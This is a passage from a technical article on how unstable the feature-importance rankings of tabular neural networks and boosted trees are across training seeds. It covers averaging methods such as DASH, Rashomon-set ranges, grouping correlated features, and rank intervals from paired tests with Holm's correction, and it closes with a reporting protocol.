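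This measure exaggerates the instability of weak features. In the six-feature example, it rises from 0.07 for A to 0.50 for F, although all the scores are equally noisy. Determining whether weak features change rank more often requires the standard deviations of the scores and the gaps between them.

Gyawali and colleagues also found less stability in more correlated pixels. But their formula correlates the pixels' importance scores, not the pixel values. Importance scores can be correlated for reasons other than a correlation in the images, so this is weak evidence about correlated features in a table.

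Caraker and colleagues used a similar index for XGBoost models on simulated tables, dividing the variation in a feature's SHAP values between models by the feature's importance. The index had a correlation of about −0.99 with true importance. This does not show that weak features vary more, because the rank correlation would be exactly −1 even if all features varied equally. The more informative result is that, among features that affected the outcome, the average index rose from 0.29 when features were uncorrelated to 0.46 when they had a correlation of 0.95 within groups.

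For the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues plotted importance against the index and classed the largest perimeter and largest area as "robust drivers", but the order of these two features flipped 48% of the time in their other XGBoost experiment. The plot uses the median index as its threshold, so about half of the features count as stable even if all of them vary a lot. Perimeter and area had index values of 0.9 to 1.0, so their SHAP values varied about as much as their average size.

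Lower-ranked features are therefore the least stable when many of them have small, similar importances and the seed moves their scores about as much as those of more important features. This is likely in an MLP with many weak inputs. The middle ranks are least stable when the weakest features have almost no effect in any run, or when noise shrinks in proportion to importance. The top ranks are least stable when the leading features are near-copies of each other, or when the table has so few rows that many features could rank first. For MLPs on ordinary tables, the support for these conditions comes mostly from the calculations above, since the detailed counts of ranks come from XGBoost and the direct evidence from networks comes from images and a very small biological dataset.

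### Fixed cut-offs

A cut-off such as "top 10" turns a small difference in scores into an all-or-nothing result. A biologist with money to study ten molecules will follow up the tenth and drop the eleventh, even if their average importances are almost the same. If the averages are equal and these two molecules are the only candidates for the last place, each makes the list in half of the runs.

A feature can have a good average rank and still often fall outside the top five. In Lin and Wang's models, the customer's payment in August had the fifth-best average rank but was among the top five features in only 51 of the 100 models. About half of all pairs of models therefore differed on whether it was in the top five, although Kendall's $W$ for the full ranking was 0.98. In 22 cases, a feature whose average rank was not among the five best took second, third or fourth place.

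Conti and colleagues derive a limit for the whole set. The chance that a run has the same top $k$ as the average ranking is at least 1 minus the sum of the misordering probabilities over all pairs with one feature inside the set and one outside. With the normal formula for $p$, the six-feature example gives:

| Cut-off | Pair at the boundary | Chance of the same set, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | B and C | 0.99 |
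| Top 3 | C and D | 0.91 |
| Top 4 | D and E | 0.81 |
| Top 5 | E and F | 0.72 |

Their limit for arbitrary distributions is much weaker and guarantees only 0.06 for the top three. In both versions, the pairs closest to the boundary contribute most of the uncertainty. A cut-off at a wide gap between scores therefore gives a more stable set than one in a cluster of similar scores, even if the noise is the same.

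Top-10 lists from different runs can overlap heavily even when their last places are filled arbitrarily. Suppose eight features always make the top 10 and the seed determines which two of ten other, equally important features fill the remaining places. Two runs then share an average of 8.4 of their top 10 features, but each of those ten features makes the list in only 20% of runs. Someone who sees a single run would conclude that only two of the ten matter.

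## Averaging over networks and grouping correlated features

If the biologist trained the network many times and averaged each molecule's importance over the runs, the averages would show that ten molecules are about equally strong candidates for the last two places. Computing such an average means training $M$ networks that differ only in the seed, measuring every feature's importance in each network on the same rows, and taking the mean. A few networks are enough to rank some pairs of features, but other pairs need hundreds, and no number is enough to rank two features that are exactly tied.

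### How many networks an average needs

For a pair of features with gap $\Delta$ and noise $\sigma$, the mean difference over $M$ independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. The averaged ranking then puts the pair in the wrong order with probability

$$p_M = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is 5% when $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma = 1.645$. Solving for $M$ gives

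$$M = 2.71\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

a formula that Caraker and colleagues also derive in *The Attribution Impossibility*.

| Gap-to-noise ratio | Misordering with one network | Networks needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 44 |
| 0.15 | 0.44 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 271 |
| 0 | 0.50 | No number is enough |

Halving the gap between two features' mean importances quadruples the number of networks needed. If each average has a 5% chance of ordering the pair wrongly, two independent averages would disagree on the order 9.5% of the time. Reducing that disagreement rate to 5% raises the constant from 2.71 to 3.80. When the ratio of the gap to its standard deviation across networks is 0.25, this increases the number of networks from 44 to 61.

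When two features are equally important, their averaged scores will almost never be exactly equal, so the software will still rank one above the other. Either order is equally likely, however many networks are averaged. Caraker and colleagues describe averaging as a method that reports ties between equally important features, but their proof assumes a "balanced" ensemble, in which each feature of a correlated group dominates in exactly the same number of models. Varying the random seed produces only approximate balance, so an averaged ranking also needs a rule for when a difference is too small to rank.

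$M$ is hard to know in advance. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio from five models, but the standard error of such an estimate is about $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$, too large to distinguish a ratio of 0.25, which needs 44 networks, from one of 0.7, which needs 6. Even the 20 MLPs trained on the breast cancer data are too few. They split 12 to 8 over whether perimeter or area ranks higher, and a 95% interval for the smaller share runs from 0.19 to 0.64. If the share were 0.19, four networks would be enough, but the interval also includes 0.5, which is a tie.

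Averaging removes only the noise that differs between networks. In the two-feature linear model with $r = 0.98$, the average over all seeds after 500 steps gives weights of 0.56 and 0.44 instead of the true 0.6 and 0.4, because training stopped early in every run. Errors from an unusual training table also remain, since all the networks share that table. SHAP's sampling error remains too if every network uses the same random samples. It is therefore better to draw fresh samples for each network when averaging, although shared samples are best for comparing networks.

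A few failed training runs can distort a mean. The median is less sensitive to them, but Caraker and colleagues calculate that it needs 1.57 times as many models to match the mean's precision when importances are normally distributed. Averaging the values left after dropping the most extreme 5% at each end requires less than 1% more models. They also argue that no unbiased method is more precise than the plain mean, but their proof uses a formula that holds only for normal distributions.

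### DASH and its hardest pair

Caraker and colleagues average SHAP importances over independently trained models, a method they call DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). They tested it on boosted trees (XGBoost), not on neural networks. On the breast cancer data, the hardest pair was the largest perimeter and the largest area, with a ratio of about 0.15. They formed ensembles of different sizes from 50 trained models. The table compares their reported flip rates with the normal formula, under both meanings of "flip rate".

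| Models averaged | Reported flip rate | Predicted chance of the wrong order | Predicted chance that two averages disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The paper concludes from the last row that 50 models are enough to settle the order, with perimeter slightly ahead. But there were only 50 models in total. If an ensemble could use each model only once, only one ensemble of 50 was possible, so the disagreement rate had to be zero. The paper doesn't say how the ensembles were drawn, but this very probably explains the zero. The formula gives a rate well above zero for 50 models, and by the paper's own calculation it takes about 120 to reach 5%. The figure for 25 is probably too low as well, because two random sets of 25 models out of 50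 share half their models on average. Training 100 models and comparing separate sets of 50 would give a fair test.

The same doubt applies to the German Credit data, where the flip rate for job type and telephone ownership fell from 40% among five models to 0% when 25 models were averaged. The paper mentions no second set of 25 to compare that average with.

In simulated data with ten features, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate for correlated pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the explanations of a single model left the rate at 16–19%, because resampling reduces only the error in explaining that model. The paper's summary says that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%, but the caption of the relevant figure describes the coefficient of variation of the importances, not the order of features. On the Taiwanese credit-card data, averages of 25 models had a mean flip rate of 4% for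 correlated pairs, but two monthly bill amounts with a correlation of 0.95 still had a rate of 16%. If this 16% is the chance of a wrong order, the formula implies that the pair needs about 70 models.

In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker and colleagues extend DASH. They train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings and keep those whose accuracy is close to the best. From these they select up to 30 that rely on the features as differently as possible, and average their SHAP values. They compared this with averaging the SHAP values of 30 models that differed only in the seed. They ran each method 50 times, and the table gives the average Spearman coefficient between the resulting rankings.

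| Data | One tuned model | Average of 30 seeds | Full DASH procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, $r = 0.9$ | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, $r = 0.9$ | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductor | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California Housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The first column exaggerates the benefit of averaging over seeds, because more than the seed could change between repetitions. The tuned model was the best of 30 models with randomly chosen settings, so its settings could change too. The simulated data were also generated anew for each repetition, whereas the real tables kept a fixed split.

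Varying the settings helped most on the breast cancer data. Carefully selecting dissimilar models added little, since a random choice from the same accurate models reached 0.919. On the simulated linear data, the full procedure took 140 seconds, compared with 234 seconds for the 30 seeds and 44 seconds for the tuned model. Caraker and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and expect them to need larger ensembles, because a greater variety of networks fit the data well.

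Explaining neural networks may take more processor time than training them. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours to explain 9,000 rows of one model with KernelSHAP. At that rate, explaining 44 networks would take about 44 days of processor time, though using fewer rows or a faster measure would reduce it. Gyawali and colleagues avoid retraining by averaging over the epochs of one run, but all these snapshots share the same starting weights.

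### Averaging importances, predictions or weights

One can also average the networks' predictions and explain the result as a single model. Because Shapley values are additive, a row's SHAP values for the averaged prediction equal the average of its SHAP values across the networks, as long as all the networks use the same background rows. Input gradients are additive too.

Averaging the networks' global importances can give a different result from computing the global importance of their averaged prediction, because global importance uses absolute values. If one network gives a feature an attribution of 0.1 for a row and another gives it −0.1, the average of the absolute values is 0.1, but the feature's attribution for the averaged prediction is zero. This matters most for useless features. In the linear case, averaging over more networks shrinks the absolute value of a useless feature's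 average weight towards zero, but doesn't lower its mean absolute weight. The theory of DASH uses the average of absolute values, while the longer procedure averages signed SHAP values row by row.

With permutation importance, the ranking can depend on whether we average the networks' importances or their predictions. In the earlier example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are near-copies ($r = 0.98$) and $x_3$ is independent. In model A, $x_1$ has a permutation importance of 1.98 and $x_2$ has zero. Model B reverses these values, and $x_3$ has 0.72 in both models. The average importance of each near-copy is 0.99, so both rank above $x_3$. But averaging the two models' predictions gives model C, in which each near-copy has an importance of 0.50 and $x_3$ ranks first.

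*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* argues for explaining the averaged predictor if the aim is to learn about the data. It defines a feature's true importance as its importance in the best possible predictor. For measures based on prediction error, a trained model's excess error over that predictor distorts the estimate. Averaging importances leaves the excess at its average level, but averaging predictions lowers it. For squared error and an averaged predictor $\bar f$, the reduction is

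$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathcal{E}(f_m) - \mathcal{E}(\bar f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_m - \bar f)^2\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the excess error. The more the networks' predictions differ, the more averaging helps. Models A and B each have an excess of 0.01, and their average has none. The paper reports supporting results on benchmark functions and on protein measurements from the UK Biobank, a large health study, although the benefit varied between importance measures.

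Caraker and colleagues take their results as evidence against explaining a single ensemble. However, the ensemble they tested was one boosted model with 2,000 trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Its stability is not evidence for or against averaging the predictions of separately trained networks.

Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, introduce XTab, a method that averages the weights of several networks. A small "mask" network takes a row as input and outputs a number for each feature. A second network then predicts the outcome from the features, each multiplied by the square of its number. The training loss pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1 and keeps their average low, so that only useful features reach the second network. XTab trains both networks several times with different seeds, averages the weights of the mask networks,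 and ranks the features by the averaged network's mean output for each.

Averaging weights can fail badly because matching hidden units can be in a different order in each network. Suppose one network computes $\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$ with one unit for each term, and another computes the same function with the two units swapped. The averaged output weights are both $(1-1)/2 = 0$, so the averaged network outputs zero for every row.

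In XTab's tests, the averaged mask often had a higher loss than a single mask but ranked the features more reliably. One simulated table had 10,000 training rows and ten features, three of which mattered. Single masks gave slightly different rankings, sometimes placing the second most important feature third, while the average of ten masks gave the correct order. Ten repetitions of the whole procedure all gave the same top three. Averaging may work because each output of a mask network corresponds to a named feature, so the outputs' constants can be meaningfully averaged across networks even when the hidden units don't match.

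Uçar and Hajiramezanali found that the method fails for deep mask networks. Their simulated table also doesn't test near-copies, because its two leading features have a correlation of only about 0.64. XTab stores one averaged mask instead of many networks, but it can't explain an already-trained network.

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, replace the average with a score that also rewards stability. They draw a new sample of rows with replacement, retrain the model, compute SHAP on the rows left out, and repeat. If $P_0$ is the share of runs in which a feature has no importance, $m$ the median of its nonzero importances and $s$ their standard deviation over all runs, the score is

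$$\mathrm{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}.$$

They tested it with XGBoost on 600 simulated rows with 1,000 features, ten of which mattered. With 1,000 runs, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12. With only ten runs, eight still did, but the lowest-ranked of the ten fell from 85th to 317th. A single SHAP run gave the strongest feature zero importance. These results support repeated training, but the comparison doesn't include a plain average over the same runs, so it doesn't show whether the formula itself helps.

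Dividing by the standard deviation $s$ penalises near-copies. A near-copy with a median importance of 0.40 and $s = 0.20$ scores 0.8, while an independent feature with a median of 0.30 and $s = 0.02$ scores 4.5. The ranking therefore depends on both importance and reproducibility. Because $s$ also reflects changes in the training rows, it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. In an MLP, $P_0$ would nearly always be zero.

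### Whether an average describes the deployed network

Feature importances averaged over 44 other networks may poorly describe the one a lender uses. For example, if the lender deployed model A, interventional SHAP would give $x_1$ an importance of 0.80 and $x_2$ an importance of zero, but averaging over models A and B would give each feature 0.40. A refusal letter based on that average could cite $x_2$, even though it did not affect the decision.

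Caraker and colleagues reply that the average has a different purpose, which is to describe what models of this kind learn from the data. They present DASH as a check on the deployed model's ranking, similar to a stress test, not as a replacement for the model. This is a good answer for the biologist, and the check also helps the lender judge whether the deployed ranking would survive retraining. But they also call the averaged ranking a "defensible explanation" for the reasons that US lenders must give refused applicants. An averaged ranking can't supply those reasons if the deployed network made the decision in another way.

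The lender could instead deploy the ensemble, so that the averaged attributions describe the model that makes the decisions. Black and colleagues propose a version that can abstain from predicting. Each network predicts a label, and a statistical test checks whether the most common label leads by more than chance would explain. With ten networks, two classes and a 5% threshold, the ensemble abstains unless at least nine networks agree.

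If the test has threshold $\alpha$ and the ensemble abstains on at most a share $\beta$ of rows, two such ensembles give different labels on at most a share $2(\alpha + \beta)$ of rows. On seven datasets, ensembles of ten networks never gave conflicting labels when both gave one, and they usually abstained on 1% to 5% of rows. The guarantee doesn't cover attributions, since networks can agree on every label and still have different gradients. On the paper's main measures, plain ensembling still doubled the agreement between attributions on average.

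Each prediction requires running ten networks, which takes little compute for small tabular models. Ten copies of the HELOC network would have about 124,000 weights and constants. When the ensemble abstains, the lender would also have to send the case to a person or another procedure.

### Methods for the whole Rashomon set

Training with many seeds samples only the networks that training tends to reach. Other methods describe importance across the Rashomon set, which contains all models that fit nearly as well as the best one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, search this set for the smallest and largest importance of each feature and report the range. They measure importance by how much the error grows when a feature's values no longer match the rest of the row.

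These ranges can be calculated exactly in the three-feature example. The table shows them across all linear models whose mean squared error is within 0.01 of model C's, a margin of less than 1% of the predictable variance.

| Shuffled | Smallest permutation importance | Largest permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 0 | 1.98 |
| $x_2$ alone | 0 | 1.98 |
| $x_3$ alone | 0.60 | 0.84 |
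| $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | 1.78 | 2.18 |

Either near-copy could be useless or the most important feature. Together, though, they matter more than $x_3$ in every one of these models.

The Rashomon Importance Distribution of Donnelly and colleagues (2023) shows how importance is spread within such a range. It takes many random samples of the rows and finds all the good models for each sample. For every possible value $t$, it records the share of good models in which the feature's importance is at most $t$, and averages this share over the samples:

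$$\mathrm{RID}_k(t) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[\frac{\bigl|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(D) : I_k(f) \le t\}\bigr|}{|\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(D)|}\right].$$

Here $D$ is a sample of rows and $\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(D)$ is its Rashomon set. This method works for sparse decision trees, where an algorithm can list every good tree. It weights all good models equally, whereas retraining weights them by how often training finds them.

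Laberge and colleagues (2023) rank one feature above another only if it is more important in every good model. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs are unranked. In the two-feature linear model with $r = 0.98$, allowing the mean squared error to rise by just over 0.0004 is enough to leave the pair unranked. In the three-feature example, every pair is unranked, since $x_1$ ranks above $x_3$ in model A and below it in model B.

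*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* notes that distributions of importance over entire model classes have so far been estimated only for simple models. For an MLP, we can train $M$ networks and keep only the comparisons on which they all agree, but the resulting partial order depends heavily on $M$. If each network independently misorders a pair with probability 0.05, 20 networks all agree only 36% of the time. At least three of the breast cancer MLPs dissented on each of 380 of the 435 feature pairs, so all the networks could agree on at most 55.

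### One importance for a group of features

The pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a narrow range because the data determine what near-copies contribute together much better than what each contributes alone. If their two importances have the same standard deviation $s$ over runs and a correlation of $c$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(I_1 + I_2) = 2s^2(1 + c), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(I_1 - I_2) = 2s^2(1 - c).$$

When two features are near-copies, higher importance for one comes with lower importance for the other, so $c$ is close to −1. The variance of the total is then close to zero, while the variance of the difference is close to $4s^2$. The two-feature linear model behaves this way because training fixes the sum of the weights long before their difference.

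The way to compute the group's importance depends on the measure. With SHAP, one adds the signed attributions within each row and then averages the absolute values of these sums. With permutation importance, one shuffles all the group's columns together, so that each row receives a complete set of values from another row. Adding up the separate importances can fail:

| Model | Separate permutation importances added | Pair shuffled together | Separate SHAP importances added | Signed SHAP values added in each row |
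|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weights 1 and 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C: weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| C altered: weights 1.5 and −0.5 | 4.92 | 1.98 | 1.60 | 0.81 |

Shuffling the columns together also preserves the correlation within the group, so it doesn't create rows in which the near-copies have conflicting values. Grouping needs no retraining, and shuffling whole groups takes fewer rounds of predictions than shuffling each column separately.

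One can find the groups by starting with each feature on its own and repeatedly merging the most correlated groups until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a judgement, and Caraker and colleagues use 0.5 in their general procedure but 0.3 for German Credit. Merging on the strongest link can also put weakly related features in the same group, such as A and C when both are correlated with B. Requiring every pair in a group to exceed the threshold prevents this, but then B can be grouped with only one of them.

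Correlation thresholds can also fail to group one-hot columns, but these are easy to group by the categorical feature they encode. XTab, for example, can sum their mask weights to give one importance for the whole feature.

A group's importance doesn't show which of its features a network uses. This matters little to the biologist if one measurement in the group is as useful as another. It matters more to a lender, because "income or debt-to-income ratio" is a vague reason for refusing a loan. Groups with many features also tend to rank higher because they contain more information. Two groups of similar importance can still swap ranks between seeds.

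### Changing the inputs or the training

Other remedies reduce the ambiguity by changing the network or its inputs. The table shows their effects on the two-feature linear model with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, $r = 0.98$ and 500 training steps. The outcome has a variance of 0.99.

| Remedy | Misordering over seeds | Rise in mean squared error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.0007 | – |
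| Average importance over 12 networks | 0.05 | 0.0007 for each network | 12 training runs and explanations |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.0026 | The two weights become nearly equal |
| First principal component only | No pair left | 0.0004 | The input is a mixture of features |
| Drop $x_2$ | No pair left | 0.0063 | $x_2$ disappears from the ranking |
| Drop $x_1$ | No pair left | 0.0143 | $x_1$ disappears from the ranking |

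Weight decay of 0.1 leaves only 0.2% of the starting difference after 500 steps, so every seed gives the same order. But it also shrinks the gap between the weights from 0.2 to 0.033, and the shared order can still be wrong because noise in the training table can put the wrong feature first. In an MLP, even strong weight decay may not lead all seeds to the same solution. For XTab, Uçar and Hajiramezanali found that dropout and limits on the size of the weights made the averaged mask's ranking more consistent, which is some evidence that regularisation helps in neural networks.

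Principal components are uncorrelated combinations of the features. For two standardised features, they are proportional to the sum and the difference, with variances of $1 + r$ and $1 - r$. Plain gradient descent on the components still learns the difference slowly, so one also has to drop or rescale the lower-variance component. Dropping it gives both features the same weight, so they tie by construction. Rescaling it lets the linear model learn the difference quickly, so different seeds give the same ranking, but on a noisy table that ranking may be wrong. With 30 features, a component usually mixes all of them, so its importance is hard to explain to a borrower or use to choose a measurement.

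Dropping one of two near-copies takes the least computation of the remedies, but its results are the easiest to misread. A common rule is to remove the feature with the highest variance inflation factor (VIF), recalculate the factors and repeat until all are below some limit. But with only two features, both have the same VIF, so the choice may depend on the order of the columns. The VIF also doesn't depend on the outcome. If the true weights were 0.9 and 0.1, dropping the first feature would raise the error by 0.032 and dropping the second by 0.0004, but their VIFs would still be equal.

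After one of two correlated features is deleted, the other gets nearly all of the pair's importance in every run. If one analyst drops perimeter and another drops area, each will get a ranking that hardly changes with the seed, but area will appear only in the first ranking and perimeter only in the second. Neither analyst can detect this disagreement by retraining, because each made the arbitrary choice before training.

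## Reporting an importance ranking with its uncertainty

A reader can't tell from a ranking whether the analyst dropped a column before training, or whether another seed would have reversed the top two features. A useful report states what the analyst varied, and ranks one feature above another only when their difference in importance is large compared with the variation between runs.

### Testing one pair of features

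Suppose a lender trains 20 MLPs on one table, changing only the seed, and computes the global SHAP importance of five features for each network, using the same rows. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Feature | Mean importance | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| Total income | 0.190 | 0.050 |
| Salary | 0.170 | 0.050 |
| Account age | 0.090 | 0.020 |
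| Recent applications | 0.075 | 0.020 |

To compare features $j$ and $k$, the lender takes the difference in importance in each network, $D_s = \hat I_j(s) - \hat I_k(s)$, and computes

$$t = \frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt{R}},$$

where $\bar D$ is the mean difference, $s_D$ its standard deviation over runs and $R$ the number of runs. If the two features had the same average importance over all possible seeds, $t$ would approximately follow Student's $t$ distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. A large value is therefore evidence that $j$ is more important on average.

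| Pair | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the difference | $t$ | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, total income | 0.110 | 0.058 | 8.5 | < 0.0001 |
| Total income, salary | 0.020 | 0.097 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Salary, account age | 0.080 | 0.054 | 6.6 | < 0.0001 |
| Account age, recent applications | 0.015 | 0.028 | 2.4 | 0.013 |

This is a paired test because it uses differences within the same network. Total income and salary have a correlation of 0.95 in the lender's table, and a network that relies more on one relies less on the other. If the lender treated their importance scores as independent, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.071 instead of 0.097, which would overstate the evidence that one feature ranks above the other.

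### Correcting for many pairs

The breast cancer data have 435 pairs of features. If all 30 features were equally important, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce an order for about 22 pairs by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, control the chance of making even one such error. They run two one-sided tests for each pair, one in each direction, which gives $P(P-1)$ tests for $P$ features. They then apply Holm's procedure:

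1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on.
3. Accept each order until a product exceeds the chosen level, such as 0.05, and leave all remaining pairs unresolved.

The lender's five features need 20 tests. Eight pairs pass easily. The next smallest p-value, for account age and recent applications, is 0.013. Its multiplier is 12, which gives 0.16, so the procedure stops and leaves the pair unresolved, although an uncorrected test would have put account age first.

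Holm's procedure is valid however the tests depend on each other, which makes it conservative. Neuhof and Benjamini also tried Min-P, which estimates the dependence by resampling the repeats. Min-P gave slightly narrower rank intervals in some simulations but did worse than Holm's procedure for one kind of tree ensemble when there were few repeats.

### From tests to rank intervals

The accepted orders limit the places a feature can take. With rank 1 for the most important feature (the paper numbers ranks the other way round), the interval for feature $k$ runs from

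$$L_k = 1 + \#\{\text{features significantly more important than } k\}$$

to

$$U_k = P - \#\{\text{features significantly less important than } k\}.$$

The lender's intervals are 1 for missed payments, 2–3 for total income and salary, and 4–5 for account age and recent applications.

Neuhof and Benjamini give a less clear-cut example, using XGBoost predictions of bicycle rentals and SHAP values for 50 rows. Hour of the day ranked first and year second. The rank intervals were 3–4 for temperature, 3–5 for working day and 4–5 for month. Temperature was significantly more important than month, but working day was not distinguishable from either. A plain numbered list can't show this, because giving all three features the same rank would hide the difference between temperature and month.

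The intervals are simultaneous, meaning that with at least the stated probability, every interval contains its feature's true rank. A reader can therefore choose features after seeing the results. Every feature whose interval includes rank $k$ or better is a candidate for the top $k$, and with at least the stated probability, the candidates include every feature that is truly in the top $k$. Three features are candidates for the lender's top two.

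A simpler method is to resample the repeats, rank the features each time, and report the middle 95% of each feature's ranks. In the paper's simulations, such intervals did not reliably contain all the true ranks at once. The test-based intervals contained them almost 100% of the time when the target was 90%, so they were wider than necessary.

The intervals can fail badly when a few extreme values dominate the averages. In a simulation with a random forest and very long-tailed SHAP values, the intervals with Holm's correction were all correct in only 8% of repetitions with 100 rows and 1% with 500. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a robust test for such data. The same problem could arise across seeds if a few networks train badly, so it is worth plotting the 20 differences before testing them.

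### What the repeats cover

An interval covers only the variation that the repeats contain.

| What changes between repeats | What the interval covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP samples, for one network | Sampling error in the explanation | Retraining, new data |
| Rows explained, for one network | The choice of rows to explain | Retraining, new training data |
| Seed, with the same training rows | Retraining on this table | Other tables from the same source |
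| Training rows, with the same seed | Sampling of the training data | Other seeds |

The bicycle intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of rows, because the 50 repeats were rows explained by a single model. In another experiment, Neuhof and Benjamini retrained the model for each repeat. They trained 10 and then 40 random forests on samples of 3,000 criminal records from a Florida county, and measured permutation importance on the same 600 rows each time.

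That table has only 6,172 records, so any two training samples shared about half their rows. Training more forests would narrow the intervals around the average for this table, but it would not show which features matter in another county. Repeating the training with different seeds is even more limited in this way, because every network is trained on the same rows.

Goldwasser and Hooker's guarantees apply to a fixed model. Their method tests whether the top-ranked feature has the largest Shapley value, then moves to the second, and stops at the first rank it can't verify. Because it doesn't correct for every pair of features, it tended to verify more top ranks than Neuhof and Benjamini's method. Goldwasser and Hooker applied it to neural networks on five tabular datasets, and the error rate stayed within the chosen limit for every row they tested.

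On German Credit, the method could not verify the top feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the applicants tested. Drawing more SHAP samples would let it do so for many of them, but a verified rank can still change when the lender retrains the model. The method also assumes that feature scores are independent, so it would need changes to work across models trained with different seeds, where the scores of nearly identical features move in opposite directions.

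### The average ranking and the next network

Training more networks makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make the networks more alike. A 95% interval for the average difference between two features is

$$\bar D \pm t^*\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt{R}},$$

while a 95% interval for the difference in the next network is

$$\bar D \pm t^*\,s_D\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{R}},$$

where $t^*$ is the 97.5% point of the $t$ distribution. The first interval shrinks towards a point as $R$ grows. The second can't become much narrower than $\pm 2s_D$. If the mean and standard deviation for total income and salary stayed the same, the lender would get:

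| Networks | Average difference | Difference in the next network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.025 to 0.065 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
| 80 | −0.002 to 0.042 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.011 to 0.029 | −0.17 to 0.21 |

With 500 networks, the lender could say that total income is more important on average. But each network would still have a 42% chance of ranking salary higher, and two networks would disagree 49% of the time. The first interval is useful for describing what networks of this kind learn from the table, and the second for judging whether a ranking will stay the same after retraining.

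Caraker and colleagues confuse the two. They call the same statistic $Z$ and state that when it is at least 1.96, a single model misorders the pair at most about 2.5% of the time. But their own formula for that probability is $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where $M$ is the number of models. For $Z = 1.96$, it gives 19% with 5 models and 35% with 25. With 25 models, $Z$ would have to be 9.8 for the probability to be 2.5%.

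Their threshold is also too low for testing the average with only five models, the number they suggest for a first check. With four degrees of freedom, the two-sided 5% threshold is 2.78, before any correction for the number of pairs.

### A reporting protocol

A report on a neural network's feature ranking should give:

1. What varied between runs and what stayed fixed, including the starting weights, batch order, training rows, rows explained, background rows and SHAP samples.
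2. The number of runs, and the rule for excluding failed ones. The analyst should set this rule before looking at any importances.
3. The accuracy of every run, or at least the range. Lin and Wang did this for their 100 XGBoost models, whose area under the ROC curve (the chance of scoring a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter) ranged only from 0.774 to 0.781.
4. Each feature's mean importance and standard deviation, with its mean rank and its lowest and highest rank. If the scores are very skewed or often zero, the median and the share of zeros are more informative.
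5. How often each feature was in the top $k$, for a $k$ chosen in advance.
6. Which features are correlated, the rule for grouping them, and each group's joint importance. Columns dropped before training belong here too.
7. Simultaneous rank intervals, with a tie wherever the order is unresolved.

Accuracy belongs in the report because a badly trained network may have an unusual ranking, but equally accurate networks can still rank features differently. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, three models classified cancers from a table of gene measurements, each using a different split into training and test data. All three classified their test samples perfectly, yet their lists of the top three features clearly differed.

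A top-$k$ frequency has sampling error. A feature that never ranks in the top three in 20 runs could still rank there in up to 14% of all runs, at 95% confidence. After 100 runs without an appearance, the upper limit is 3%.

### The invented example, filled in

For the lender's 20 networks, the report might begin: "We trained 20 MLPs with different starting weights and batch orders. Every network used the same 8,000 training rows, 2,000 test rows, 500 explained rows, 100 background rows and SHAP samples. No run failed, and test accuracy ranged from 81.2% to 81.9%." The ranking follows, again with invented numbers.

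| Feature | Mean importance (standard deviation) | Mean rank (range) | In the top three | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.300 (0.030) | 1.05 (1–2) | 100% | 1 |
| Total income | 0.190 (0.050) | 2.40 (1–4) | 95% | 2–3 |
| Salary | 0.170 (0.050) | 2.65 (2–4) | 95% | 2–3 |
| Account age | 0.090 (0.020) | 4.20 (3–5) | 10% | 4–5 |
| Recent applications | 0.075 (0.020) | 4.70 (4–5) | 0% | 4–5 |

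The ranges in the third column describe single networks, so they are wider than the intervals in the last column, which describe the average ranking. Total income came first in one network and fourth in another, but on average it is second or third.

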